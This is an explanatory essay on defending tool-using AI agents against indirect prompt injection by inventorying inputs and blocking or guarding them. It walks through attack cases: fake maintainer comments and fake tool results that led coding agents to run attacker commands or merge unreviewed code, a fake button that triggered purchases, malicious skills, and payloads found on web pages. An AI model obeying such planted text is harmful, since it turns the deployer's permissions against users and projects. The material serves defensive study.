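# Sorting the Inputs of Tool-Using AI Agents by What the Deployer Can Control

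## What an agent reads and what its deployer can control

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (search a folder, open a web page, send a message) and work with what they return. The deployer is the person or organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and runs it. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers to the deployer, some of whom may write it to make the agent do something for them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and nobody has found a way to stop it completely inside the model. The deployer therefore has to sort the agent's inputs into those it can keep away from the model altogether and those it must let in because the agent cannot do its job without them, even though strangers can write to them.

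A hypothetical agent looks after a public software repository, the shared online store of a program's code and its history. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request), and anyone can comment under it. The project's maintainers, who have the right to change the code, have set the agent up to read issues, comments, the code, web pages that issues link to, and notes it wrote during earlier runs. It can post comments, and it can propose code changes, which a maintainer then accepts or rejects.

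### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and the maintenance agent would work in much the same way. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment, and the user's request, such as finding out why the installer crashes. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to fetch the issue in which someone reported the crash. The software carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model's input now includes the text of the issue, and the model may next ask to open a page that the issue's author linked. The software then appends the text of that page too. The loop ends when the model answers without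 requesting another tool call.

The context is all the text the model receives for one step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence that came in with the second tool call is normally still there at the fortieth. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far, which can still include a stranger's text in a new form.

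Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, put the loop into notation. Let c be the context and o the state of everything outside it, such as the repository or an inbox. The model picks an action from the context alone:

a = T_LLM(c)

The software then updates both, so that the pair (c, o) becomes

(T_int(a, c), T_ext(a, o))

where T_int appends whatever the tools returned and T_ext carries out the effects, such as a posted comment. The notation has no separate slot for who wrote a given sentence. If the model is to have that information, it has to arrive as more context. But T_int and T_ext are ordinary software, and the deployer can set firm rules for both: what the software may append to the context, and which effects it may carry out. The step between them is a prediction by the model, which the deployer can influence but cannot fix in advance.

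### Why the model cannot reliably tell the sources apart

Vendors do try to mark the sources. In Codex, every item of the initial prompt carries a role, ranked from system through developer and user down to assistant. These labels help, but they do not work like the barriers in older software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difference. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can pass a customer's name into a query in a form that the engine will never execute. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens so far. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The model may act on that line as if the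 recruiter had written it. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem in the way that programmers mitigated SQL injection.

Part of the reason seems to be that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by probing models' internal states. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion about the speaker was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

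Could better training close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot close it entirely. Suppose an ideal detector looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate it can reach is

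½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both sources produce the same spread of representations and 1 if the two spreads never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the ideal detector is still wrong one time in twenty. For single words the overlap is certain, because "the" starts out as the same vector whoever wrote it, but that alone proves little. For the later layers, where the model has mixed each word with its surroundings and settles on an action, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, and they cite the success of known attacks in its support. This makes the paper a good argument against relying on the model for a guarantee. It does not tell a deployer how often a well-trained model will fail. It also leaves out, explicitly, any design in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead, and that is the kind of design a deployer can build.

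Vendors' guidance on this has been uneven. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, objected to a Google paper that told developers to keep trusted instructions and outside content unambiguously apart within the prompt, because he thinks this is impossible. Google concedes the point a little later in the paper and adds that every cycle of the loop gives malicious data another opening.

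### Deployer, user and outsider

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions and gives each instruction a level of authority. The developer is usually the deployer. The user is the person whose request the agent is working on. An outsider is anyone who has no authority to instruct the agent but can write text it may read.

In the repository, the maintainers together are the deployer, and a maintainer who asks the agent to look into a crash is its user. The stranger who reported the crash is an outsider, even if her report is useful. The same maintainer becomes an outsider when she files a bug with another project that runs its own agent. A run can also have no user. Google's *Focus on Agents* notes that a deployer can configure an agent to start automatically when some event occurs, and maintainers might well have theirs start whenever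 a new issue appears. A stranger whose issue starts a run is still an outsider with no authority over what happens in it, because the instruction to look at new issues came from the maintainers.

The difference between users and outsiders is also the difference between direct and indirect prompt injection, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms. In a direct injection, the person typing to the agent tries to override the deployer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts text into content that the agent will later fetch, and never needs to address the agent. Zhang and colleagues assume that such an attacker cannot change the user's request, the deployer's instructions, the tool definitions or the software that runs the loop. The attacker can send an email, publish a web page, edit a shared document, insert a database record or tamper with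 a stored note. To attack the maintenance agent, an outsider would only need to open an issue or change a page that someone else's issue already links to.

Suppose a stranger adds a paragraph to a bug report, and the agent reads it and copies a private configuration file into a public comment. The stranger could not have opened that file directly. David C calls a model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy". The model holds permissions that the attacker lacks, and the attacker can get it to use them.

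### Two questions and three classes

An input channel is a route by which text reaches the context, such as a tool result, a file or an error message. For each channel the deployer can ask:

- Can I keep this input out without losing the task?
- Who can write to it?

If only people entitled to direct the agent can write to a channel, its content is trusted, and the agent may act on it. If anyone else can write to the channel, its content is untrusted. The deployer should block an untrusted channel if the agent can do its task without it. Otherwise, the deployer has to admit the input and guard against it by limiting the effects it can have.

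| Can outsiders write to it? | Can the deployer keep it out without losing the task? | Class | In the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blocked | Linked web pages, if the agent can handle bug reports without them |
| Yes | No | Admitted and guarded against | The text of a bug report |
| No | No | Admitted as trusted | Contribution rules that only maintainers can edit |
| No | Yes | Admitted as trusted, if at all | The maintainers' own release calendar |

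The calendar poses no injection problem either way, so whether to include it is a question of usefulness and cost.

Blocking an input means keeping it from the model with a fixed rule that software applies before the model receives anything. For example, a rule that the software never fetches pages outside a short list of sites works whatever the pages contain. Instructing the agent to ignore linked pages does not block them, because they are still in the context. A filter that looks for suspicious wording does not count as blocking either, and David C warns against relying on such filters because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

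*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent cannot treat the remaining outside text purely as information, because real tasks are full of outside instructions that the agent needs, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in first. Bug reports are an even plainer case. The steps that reproduce a crash are instructions from a stranger, and an agent that refuses to follow any of them will not reproduce the crash. The deployer therefore cannot empty the guarded class by telling the agent to disregard what outsiders ask for, and must instead limit what the agent does after reading it.

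### Control over access and control over content

The literature mostly sorts inputs only into "trusted" and "untrusted". *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Zhang and colleagues' almost identically named project, applies these words to tools that fetch data. A tool is trusted if the agent's own system fully controls it. In the paper's email client example, the tools that fetch contacts and drafts are trusted, while those that fetch messages and attachments are not, because outside senders can write the contents.

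A deployer has control over access to a source if it can decide whether the agent reads it, and control over content if it can decide what the source contains. It can have the first without the second. A company that hosts its own wiki, for example, owns the server, decides who may log in, and can cut off the agent's access at any time. But an employee may have pasted in a customer's email or a supplier's installation guide, neither of which the company wrote. Control over the content of the drafts folder looks doubtful for the same reason, because a draft reply often quotes the message it answers.

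Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule. They treat all content from outside the agent's own software as untrusted, including database records and stored notes that began outside, even when a legitimate tool returns it. This rule is safer and would catch the pasted email. But under it, nearly every run of a useful agent will contain untrusted text, and the label alone doesn't help the deployer decide which sources the agent could do without. To decide that, the deployer also needs to ask the question about access.

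A single channel may also have several authors. Li and colleagues note that a web page can combine the owner's text with an advertising banner whose space anyone can buy, and in their web page tests they plant the attacker's text only in the banner. An issue in the repository can likewise contain a stranger's report, a maintainer's reply and a comment from someone else. If the deployer classifies the issue as a whole, the maintainer's reply is trusted no more than the stranger's report. Classifying by author avoids this, but only if software outside the model keeps an integrity label on each piece, recording how far it is trusted. The agent's notes are even harder to classify. Only the agent writes them, in a folder that the maintainers own, but a note that summarises an issue may still contain what the stranger wanted it to. Notes are one example of a return path, a route by which an agent's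 output becomes input again.

### Measuring the result

Researchers judge a defence by two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence in place, and researchers usually report it both with and without an attack. Either figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

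Many of the published numbers come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking settings. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases, and fixed checks on the state of the simulated environment determine whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. AgentDojo is still in use, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of tasks and attackers' goals. AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, has 60 tasks, 20 of them set in GitHub repositories, and 560 test cases. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text.

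That last requirement changes the results a good deal. In AgentDyn, 37.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, now an old model, when it had no defence. When Li and colleagues added ProtectAI, a filter that screens tool outputs for injected instructions, the rate fell to 0.85%. But utility in the absence of attacks fell from 53% to zero, because the filter could not distinguish the helpful instructions from the planted ones.

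## Listing the inputs and who can write to each

A deployer can sort only the inputs it knows about, and most agents have more inputs than their list of tools suggests, because tool results make up only part of the context and a single result can contain text from several people. A dependable inventory therefore starts from the context and traces each piece of text back to whoever can write it.

### From the context back to the code

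The deployer can run the agent on a few typical tasks and save the full prompt the software sends to the model at each step. It then finds the code that added each string in the saved prompts. If the code fills in a variable, the deployer traces the value back to where it entered the system and asks who could have supplied it. A few test runs will not reach every branch of the code, since many error messages appear only when something breaks. The deployer should therefore also search the code for every place that adds text to the prompt, and check that each one is on the list of inputs.

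For each input, the deployer writes down:

- who can write to it
- what makes the agent read it
- whether the agent itself writes to it

How easily an attacker can use an input depends partly on what makes the agent read it. Anyone can start a run of the maintenance agent by opening an issue, and can try again with different wording, whereas a planted web page has no effect until the agent follows a link to it. Asking whether the agent itself can write to an input identifies where its output may return as input. Text that the agent wrote may repeat what a stranger told it, so "the agent" is never a complete answer to who wrote something.

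Each field needs its own entry. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the fields of several common tools this way. In a shared drive, for example, the service assigns each file's ID, but whoever uploads the file chooses its name. In a GitHub issue, a stranger can write the body, while GitHub supplies the author's name.

### An inventory for the maintenance agent

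Suppose that the maintainers wrote most of the agent's tools themselves, but that a separate company runs the tool that fetches web pages. Their inventory might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | What makes the agent read it | Does the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Maintainers | Every run | No |
| Descriptions of the maintainers' own tools | Maintainers | Every run | No |
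| Description of the web page tool | The company that runs the tool | Every run | No |
| Title and text of an issue | Anyone with an account | Opening an issue starts a run | No |
| Text of a comment | Anyone with an account | The agent fetches the issue | Yes |
| Author's display name | The author | It arrives with each issue or comment | No |
| Author's account number and role | The hosting platform; maintainers grant roles | It arrives with each issue or comment | No |
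| Code on the main branch | Maintainers, and anyone whose change a maintainer accepted | The agent opens a file | Yes, if a maintainer accepts its proposal |
| File names in a proposed change | Whoever proposed the change | The agent lists the changed files | Yes, in its own proposals |
| Text of a linked web page | The page's owner, and anyone the owner lets write there | The agent follows a link | No |
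| Error messages and test output | The programmers of the tool or test, and whoever supplied the text it repeats | A call fails or a test runs | In part, because errors often repeat the agent's own request |
| Notes from earlier runs | The agent, using anything it has read | Every run | Yes |

Some of these rows are easy to get wrong. Code on the main branch can contain a stranger's text even though a maintainer has accepted every change. A maintainer who reviews a stranger's change mostly checks what the program will do, and may pay little attention to a comment that doesn't affect the program but that the agent will read. Error messages and test output can also contain a stranger's text. A tool that cannot find a file usually includes the file's name in its error message, and a stranger who proposes a test can make it print anything.

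### Sorting by tool instead of by field

Labeling whole tools is quicker, as Sequeira and Iqbal do in *Agent-Sentry*. They separate retrieval tools from action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by sending or deleting an email. They also divide retrieval tools into trusted and untrusted, the split mentioned earlier with the email client. Their runtime checks rely on these labels and on the assumption that an attacker's text can enter only through the results of untrusted retrieval tools.

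A saved draft can contain text the employee didn't write, such as a quoted message from a stranger. When she asks the agent to finish her drafts, it calls the tool that fetches them, and the stranger's message enters the context labeled as trusted, even though the agent never called the tool that reads email. The contact list may have the same problem if the email client saves new senders automatically, because senders choose their own display names.

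Action tools also return text. A tool that posts a comment might return the updated thread, including anything strangers have added in the meantime. Under Sequeira and Iqbal's assumption, that result could not contain an attacker's words.

Labelling by tool is still a reasonable first pass, and it takes little work. A deployer that wants to keep it can mark the drafts tool as untrusted, but then the employee's own sentences count as untrusted too. To avoid this, the deployer needs an email client that stores the quoted message separately from what she typed, and a tool that returns the two as separate fields.

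### Tool descriptions

Before the agent calls any tool, it has already read a description of each one. Many agents get these descriptions from outside, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that other people run. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, ranks them as the least trusted of five kinds of text:

tool descriptions < results of untrusted tools < results of trusted tools < user's messages < system instructions

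Data that comes from several sources takes the lowest level among them. If the agent drafts a comment from a maintainer's request and a scraped web page, the draft takes the web page's level. Chinaei puts tool descriptions at the lowest level because the operator of a tool server, or someone who has broken into it, can change them. *SPA* (2026) notes that a malicious description can lead an agent to pick or misuse a tool before the agent has seen any tool output.

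Other threat models rest on the opposite assumption. Choi and colleagues assume that the tools are benign and that the attacker cannot alter the system prompt, which in their account includes the tool descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also put tool definitions beyond the attacker's reach, and Sequeira and Iqbal trust the tools' implementations. Their attacker is a member of the public who posts comments or sends emails, and they do not claim that a poisoned description would be harmless. Chinaei also considers a dishonest or compromised supplier. A deployer has to decide which of these attackers it faces, and the answer can differ from tool to tool. The maintainers' own descriptions belong with their standing instructions, unlike the description of the web page tool.

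Poisoned text of this kind has already reached users. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that takes messages from chat services and can run commands on its owner's computer. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that anyone can publish in a public registry. One skill claimed to fetch stock prices but had no financial function. Its instruction file listed a separate program as a requirement and directed the user to a download that the attacker controlled. OpenClaw loaded such files without checking where they came from and gave them the same authority as its operator's instructions, so the agent would pass the installation steps on to the user as if they were legitimate.

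It is less clear that tool descriptions belong below raw web text. Far fewer people can write to them, but the agent reads them in every run. Applying Chinaei's rule for combined data to everything in the context would also drop every action to the lowest level, because the descriptions are there at every step. The rule works only if the software counts just the sources of the data each action uses. A deployer can avoid most of these problems by saving a copy of each description and giving the model that copy, so that a new version from the server has no effect until a maintainer has read it.

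### When the user is a stranger

Chinaei leaves malicious users out of scope, and Sequeira and Iqbal assume that the user is trustworthy. That suits an agent whose users are its maintainers, but not a shop's chat assistant, which anyone on the internet can talk to. It also wouldn't suit the maintenance agent if the maintainers let any commenter summon it by name. The commenter would then be the user of that run but have no more authority over the repository than before. The deployer should treat a request from such a user as untrusted whenever it would have the agent do something the user could not have done alone.

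A trustworthy user can also include text that a stranger wrote. For example, a maintainer might paste a crash log from a forum into her request. Software that records only who sent the message will attribute both the request and the log to her.

The software may also misidentify the user. OpenClaw's operators can list the people who may send the agent messages through a chat service. In 13 security advisories, Suwansathit and colleagues found that the software checked this list against names that account holders could change. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could pass as the user whose permanent ID was alice. On Telegram, if a permitted user gave up a username, whoever claimed it next would inherit the permission. OpenClaw's developers had written tests to confirm that matching by name worked. They repaired both integrations by comparing only the permanent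 ID that the platform assigns. But OpenClaw's Slack integration could match display names until version 2026.5.3, according to OffSeq's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86*. This is why the maintainers' inventory gives the author's display name and account number separate rows.

### Inputs that OpenClaw's developers missed

Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Four of them concern text that reached the model through chat channel metadata, headers in logs, link names, and file paths, which nobody had treated as sources of instructions.

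- **Channel metadata.** A Slack channel has a topic and a description. NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that OpenClaw could copy both into the system prompt. Text from whoever could edit the channel's topic thus gained the standing of the operator's own instructions, though only, as GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026) notes, where the operator had switched Slack on.
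- **Log headers.** A program that connects to a server sends headers, short fields that describe the program and where the request comes from. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) describes how OpenClaw wrote some of these into its logs unaltered, even when the connection closed before the program had identified itself. An outsider who could reach the server could therefore write to the logs.
- **Link names.** OpenClaw inserted the title and address of a linked resource into the prompt, as Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026) explains. An attacker could put text in either field, and the agent did not have to open the link to read it.
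- **File paths.** OpenClaw also put the path of its working folder into the system prompt. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27001*, a folder name containing line breaks or invisible characters could break up the prompt and add instructions to it. The developers now strip out those characters, but a folder name made of ordinary words still reaches the model.

The logs are one reason an inventory should also record what makes the agent read each input. In *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, Underhill (2026) quotes OpenClaw's developers, who pointed out that the flaw has limited impact if nobody feeds the logs to a model. But OpenClaw can read its own logs to troubleshoot problems, so many users' logs may reach a model anyway. Eye Security, the firm that discovered the flaw, planted text in a test system's logs, and the agent noticed it and raised an alert. The test confirms that a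 stranger could get text into the logs, but it isn't evidence that an attack would have worked.

Four advisories out of 470 is a small share, and Suwansathit and colleagues count only 11 that concern the model's context at all. These counts probably understate the problem, since people who search for software bugs are more likely to look for a missing password check than for a channel topic in a prompt. The mistake is not limited to chat software. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines an attacker who needs no document or website and controls only the label that names the source of each reading an agent receives. It also notes that such labels often come from industrial control systems or data brokers, and that the agent's own software copies them into the prompt.

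A list of tools would have revealed few of these inputs, but tracing each string in the prompt to its source would have immediately identified the channel topic and the folder name.

### When one field passes for another

An attacker can misdirect an agent by supplying false data, without planting an instruction. In an example from *SPA*, an agent follows exactly the steps its user intended but transfers money to an account number that an attacker supplied. Choi and colleagues describe a method, which they call agent data injection, that makes an agent treat such a value as if it came from a trustworthy field.

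Software gives tool results to the model as structured text, with punctuation and labels separating fields, emails and tool calls. An ordinary program parses this text by exact rules, so the body of an email remains the body whatever it contains. A language model infers the structure from how the text looks. An attacker can therefore write an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another from a different sender. The model may then behave as if the tool had returned two messages when it returned only one.

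Choi and colleagues put the difference from ordinary injection into notation. Let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text, with ‖ meaning that one text has been added to another. The attacker can add text only to D_U. In an ordinary instruction injection, the model responds roughly as if that text were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

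In a data injection, it responds as if the text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The agent continues the user's task but uses false facts, so a defence that looks for planted instructions or for actions unrelated to the task has little to detect.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on products that people already use. On a test shopping site, they posted a review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same ID as the purchase button. Users who asked for a summary of the reviews could end up buying the product, because the agent tried to click "Read More" and clicked the purchase button instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked for approval before clicking, but did not show what it was about to click. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives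 page elements random IDs that an attacker cannot predict.

The other two demonstrations resemble the work of the maintenance agent, and both succeeded against Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, the user asked the agent to apply a fix that a maintainer had recommended under an issue. A stranger's comment contained a fake second comment with a maintainer's name and role, and the agent mistook the command in it for the maintainer's fix. In the other, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. The attacker's description of the change contained a fake earlier tool call and result showing harmless code. The agent reviewed that code without ever fetching the real change, then moved to merge the real change. These agents ask the user before they run a command, but the same misled model explains why the command is needed. In the first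 demonstration, it presented the attacker's command as the maintainer's suggestion.

Choi and colleagues tested the attack on six models with 157 short cases, which asked questions such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% on summaries of web pages. The imitation punctuation did not have to be correct. On JSON, variants with other punctuation succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 35.8% to 43.3% of attempts, compared with 41.8% for the standard version. Exact punctuation mattered more on web page summaries, where the attack always worked with it but inexact variants succeeded in 20% to 53.3% of attempts. All six models date from 2025, so the rates for current models may differ.

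Choi and colleagues then tested a complete agent, running GPT-5.2, on 96 AgentDojo tasks. Without any added defence, the benchmark's 935 instruction injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time, while 108 new data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. The added defences did little for the most part:

| Defence | How it works | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Only the model's own training | 49.1% |
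| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens what the agent reads for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes its plan before reading outside text | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Software adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | One model reads outside text and another chooses actions | 25.0% |
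| CaMeL, normal | Also labels data by origin and checks rules before each action | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules restrict which calls the agent can make, and with what values | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0% |

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 data injections, though it caught about a third of the instruction injections. The normal version of CaMeL did worse than its design should allow, because a bug dropped the label whenever the reading model extracted a value. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% with no defence.

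Random tags kept utility at 83.3% and are simple to add. They failed mostly on tasks that use a whole list, such as adding up transactions, where the agent included the fake entry even though it had the wrong tag. In the tests on models alone, Choi and colleagues also tried stripping punctuation from untrusted fields. On JSON this cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, but it also damaged links and file paths, and the models' accuracy without any attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

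The attacker must know the format in which the agent receives data. Anyone can look up the format for software that runs on the user's own machine. Some formats exist only on a vendor's servers, but Choi and colleagues got the models to reveal them. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but that his team had not heard of any fix. The Hacker News also found no public report of attackers using it outside research.

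### Keeping the origin outside the text

In the attack that used the maintainer's name, GitHub had a correct record of who wrote the comment, and the tool reported it accurately. The model went wrong by inferring the author from the text. Instructing agents to follow only the maintainers' advice doesn't protect against this, because the agents in that demonstration were already trying to do so. Software has to record the origin of each piece of text when it arrives, and any rule that depends on the origin has to check that record.

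In OpenClaw, an agent in one session could send a message to an agent in another, and the software stored the message under the role "user", because model providers accept only certain roles. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that nothing then distinguished it from a message a person had typed. The developers fixed this by keeping the role but adding a separate record of whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. The code that builds the agent's memory now checks this record and leaves out messages from other sessions. The software also puts a short note in front of such messages for the model to read. The note may help, but unlike the check in the memory code, it is ordinary text that a stranger can imitate and the model can overlook.

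For each row of the inventory, the maintainers should be able to point to where their software records the input's origin. For comments, this record can be the account number the platform returns with the text. If there is no such record, as with notes the agent saved before anyone labelled them, the maintainers have to assume the text came from the least trusted person who could have contributed to it.

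## Deciding which inputs to block and which to admit

Once the inventory is complete, the deployer can take each input that outsiders can write to and work through three steps:

1. Run some typical tasks without the input. If the agent still completes them, remove the tool or source that supplies it.
2. If too many tasks fail, try a narrower version of the input. The software could fetch pages only from certain sites, use a stored copy in place of the live page, or pass on a number or a choice from a fixed list in place of free text.
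3. Admit whatever the agent still needs, and guard against it.

Almost any input helps occasionally, so the deployer has to consider how much worse the agent does without it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the maintainers rerun their agent on 100 old issues, and it resolves 60 when it can read linked web pages and 58 when it can't. They would probably accept the loss and block the pages. If it resolved only 30 without them, they would look for a narrower version of the input to admit. The acceptable loss also depends on how much harm an attacker could do, so there is no fixed threshold. An agent that only drafts replies for a maintainer to check can be allowed more inputs than one that posts them itself.

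The answer can also differ between jobs. The agent doesn't need web pages to spot duplicate bug reports, but it may need a library's documentation to answer a question about that library. The maintainers can give the web page tool only to runs that answer questions.

Removing a tool blocks a source only if the agent has no other way to reach it. An agent that can run commands on a computer with internet access can download a page without the web page tool. In OpenClaw, a link's title reached the model even if the agent never opened the link.

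### Injections on public web pages

How much a deployer gains by blocking web pages depends partly on how many contain injections. Google and the security firm Forcepoint both published findings on this in April 2026.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2–3 billion pages. Its researchers first looked for popular injection phrases. They then had Gemini, Google's model, classify the intent of each match and judge whether the text seemed out of place, and finally reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone, and harmless requests to add context to summaries. Some site owners used injections to promote their businesses, and others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete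 files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. The scan also misses injections with unusual wording and most social media, which Common Crawl does not collect. It covered only page content, so it can't show how often agents followed the injected instructions.

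Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten cases that Forcepoint found on live sites. One aimed to make agents send a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another to make them delete what looks like a backup folder. Others seem less serious, such as one that asks for a poem about corn. Sewani thinks the reuse of templates on several sites points to organised tooling. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor the other company it covers found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

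In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the count that Google's report lacks. They searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, about 8 in a million. After adding cases from two other sources, they found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections. The most common template is a request for random numbers, so copying of a known trick is at least as likely an explanation as organised crime.

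A deployer can turn such a rate into a chance of exposure. If a fraction p of pages contain an injection, a randomly chosen page is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen pages are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one injection is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With invented values of p = 0.0001 and n = 5,000, this comes to about 39%. With the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, it is about 4%. If the model obeys only a share s of the injections it reads, the deployer can replace p with p × s to estimate the chance that it obeys at least one. At s = 3.9%, the highest average rate for any page format in tests by Khodayari and colleagues, the 39% falls to about 2%.

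The measured rate may be too low or too high. It is a lower bound on injections in the archive because the search missed unfamiliar wording and most other languages, and a site can also show an injection only to AI agents. However, 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were in HTTP headers, technical fields that accompany a page and that a web page tool may discard. The pages are also not independent. All 9,676 came from 285 hosts, so an agent that reads many pages from one site will probably meet either no injections or a great many.

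The web average is mostly irrelevant to the maintenance agent, because anyone can open an issue that links to a page they have prepared, and p is 1 for that page.

### Why a filter for suspicious wording doesn't block an input

If a deployer admits every page except those flagged by a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections, even a small error rate can block far more clean pages than bad ones, because so few pages contain injections. Suppose the classifier catches every injection and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages (again, invented figures). In a million pages with 8 injections, it would flag those 8 along with about 10,000 clean pages.

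Real injections are also hard to distinguish from text about injections. Sewani points out that security articles quote the same phrases that attackers use, so a filter has to distinguish pages that address an AI from pages that give an example. Google found that most matches in a naive search were harmless. Khodayari and colleagues matched 27,860 passages in Common Crawl against a list of nearly 4,000 phrases, and fewer than half were injections.

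Even a much more accurate classifier would not count as blocking, because its decision depends on the text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes. It may also miss false data that contains no instruction, as Prompt Guard did with Choi and colleagues' data injections. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* recommends filters as a first wave of protection but says they are "not foolproof" on their own. A deployer can add a filter to an input it has admitted, but should still classify that input as untrusted.

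### Narrowing by site and by time

An allowlist specifies the only sites from which an agent may fetch anything. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a settings screen with one for Codex. Users can also restrict the types of request the agent may make, for example to those that fetch a page without submitting a form. This makes it harder to send data out, although the agent can still put data in the address of a page it requests.

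A well-known site may still be unsafe. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, but job boards, web hosts and shops had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in user comments. The deployer should therefore choose sites by who can write there. If the maintainers allowed an entire code-hosting site, they would admit pages that any account holder can publish. They could instead allow only the documentation of particular projects, and check periodically that the same people still control it.

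A stored copy protects the agent only from changes made to a page after the software saved it. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older versions of the pages on which they had found injections. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier, so even a year-old copy would have avoided the injections on only about a third of these pages. A stored copy is much more useful if a maintainer reads it before the agent does, which is practical for a few dozen documentation pages but not for the open web.

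The software can also pass on to the model only the text that a browser visibly displays. This would keep out about 87% of the injections in the combined data, which were hidden, for instance in headers, comments in the page's code, or text the same colour as the background. Attackers could respond by putting injections in visible text, so the remaining text is still untrusted.

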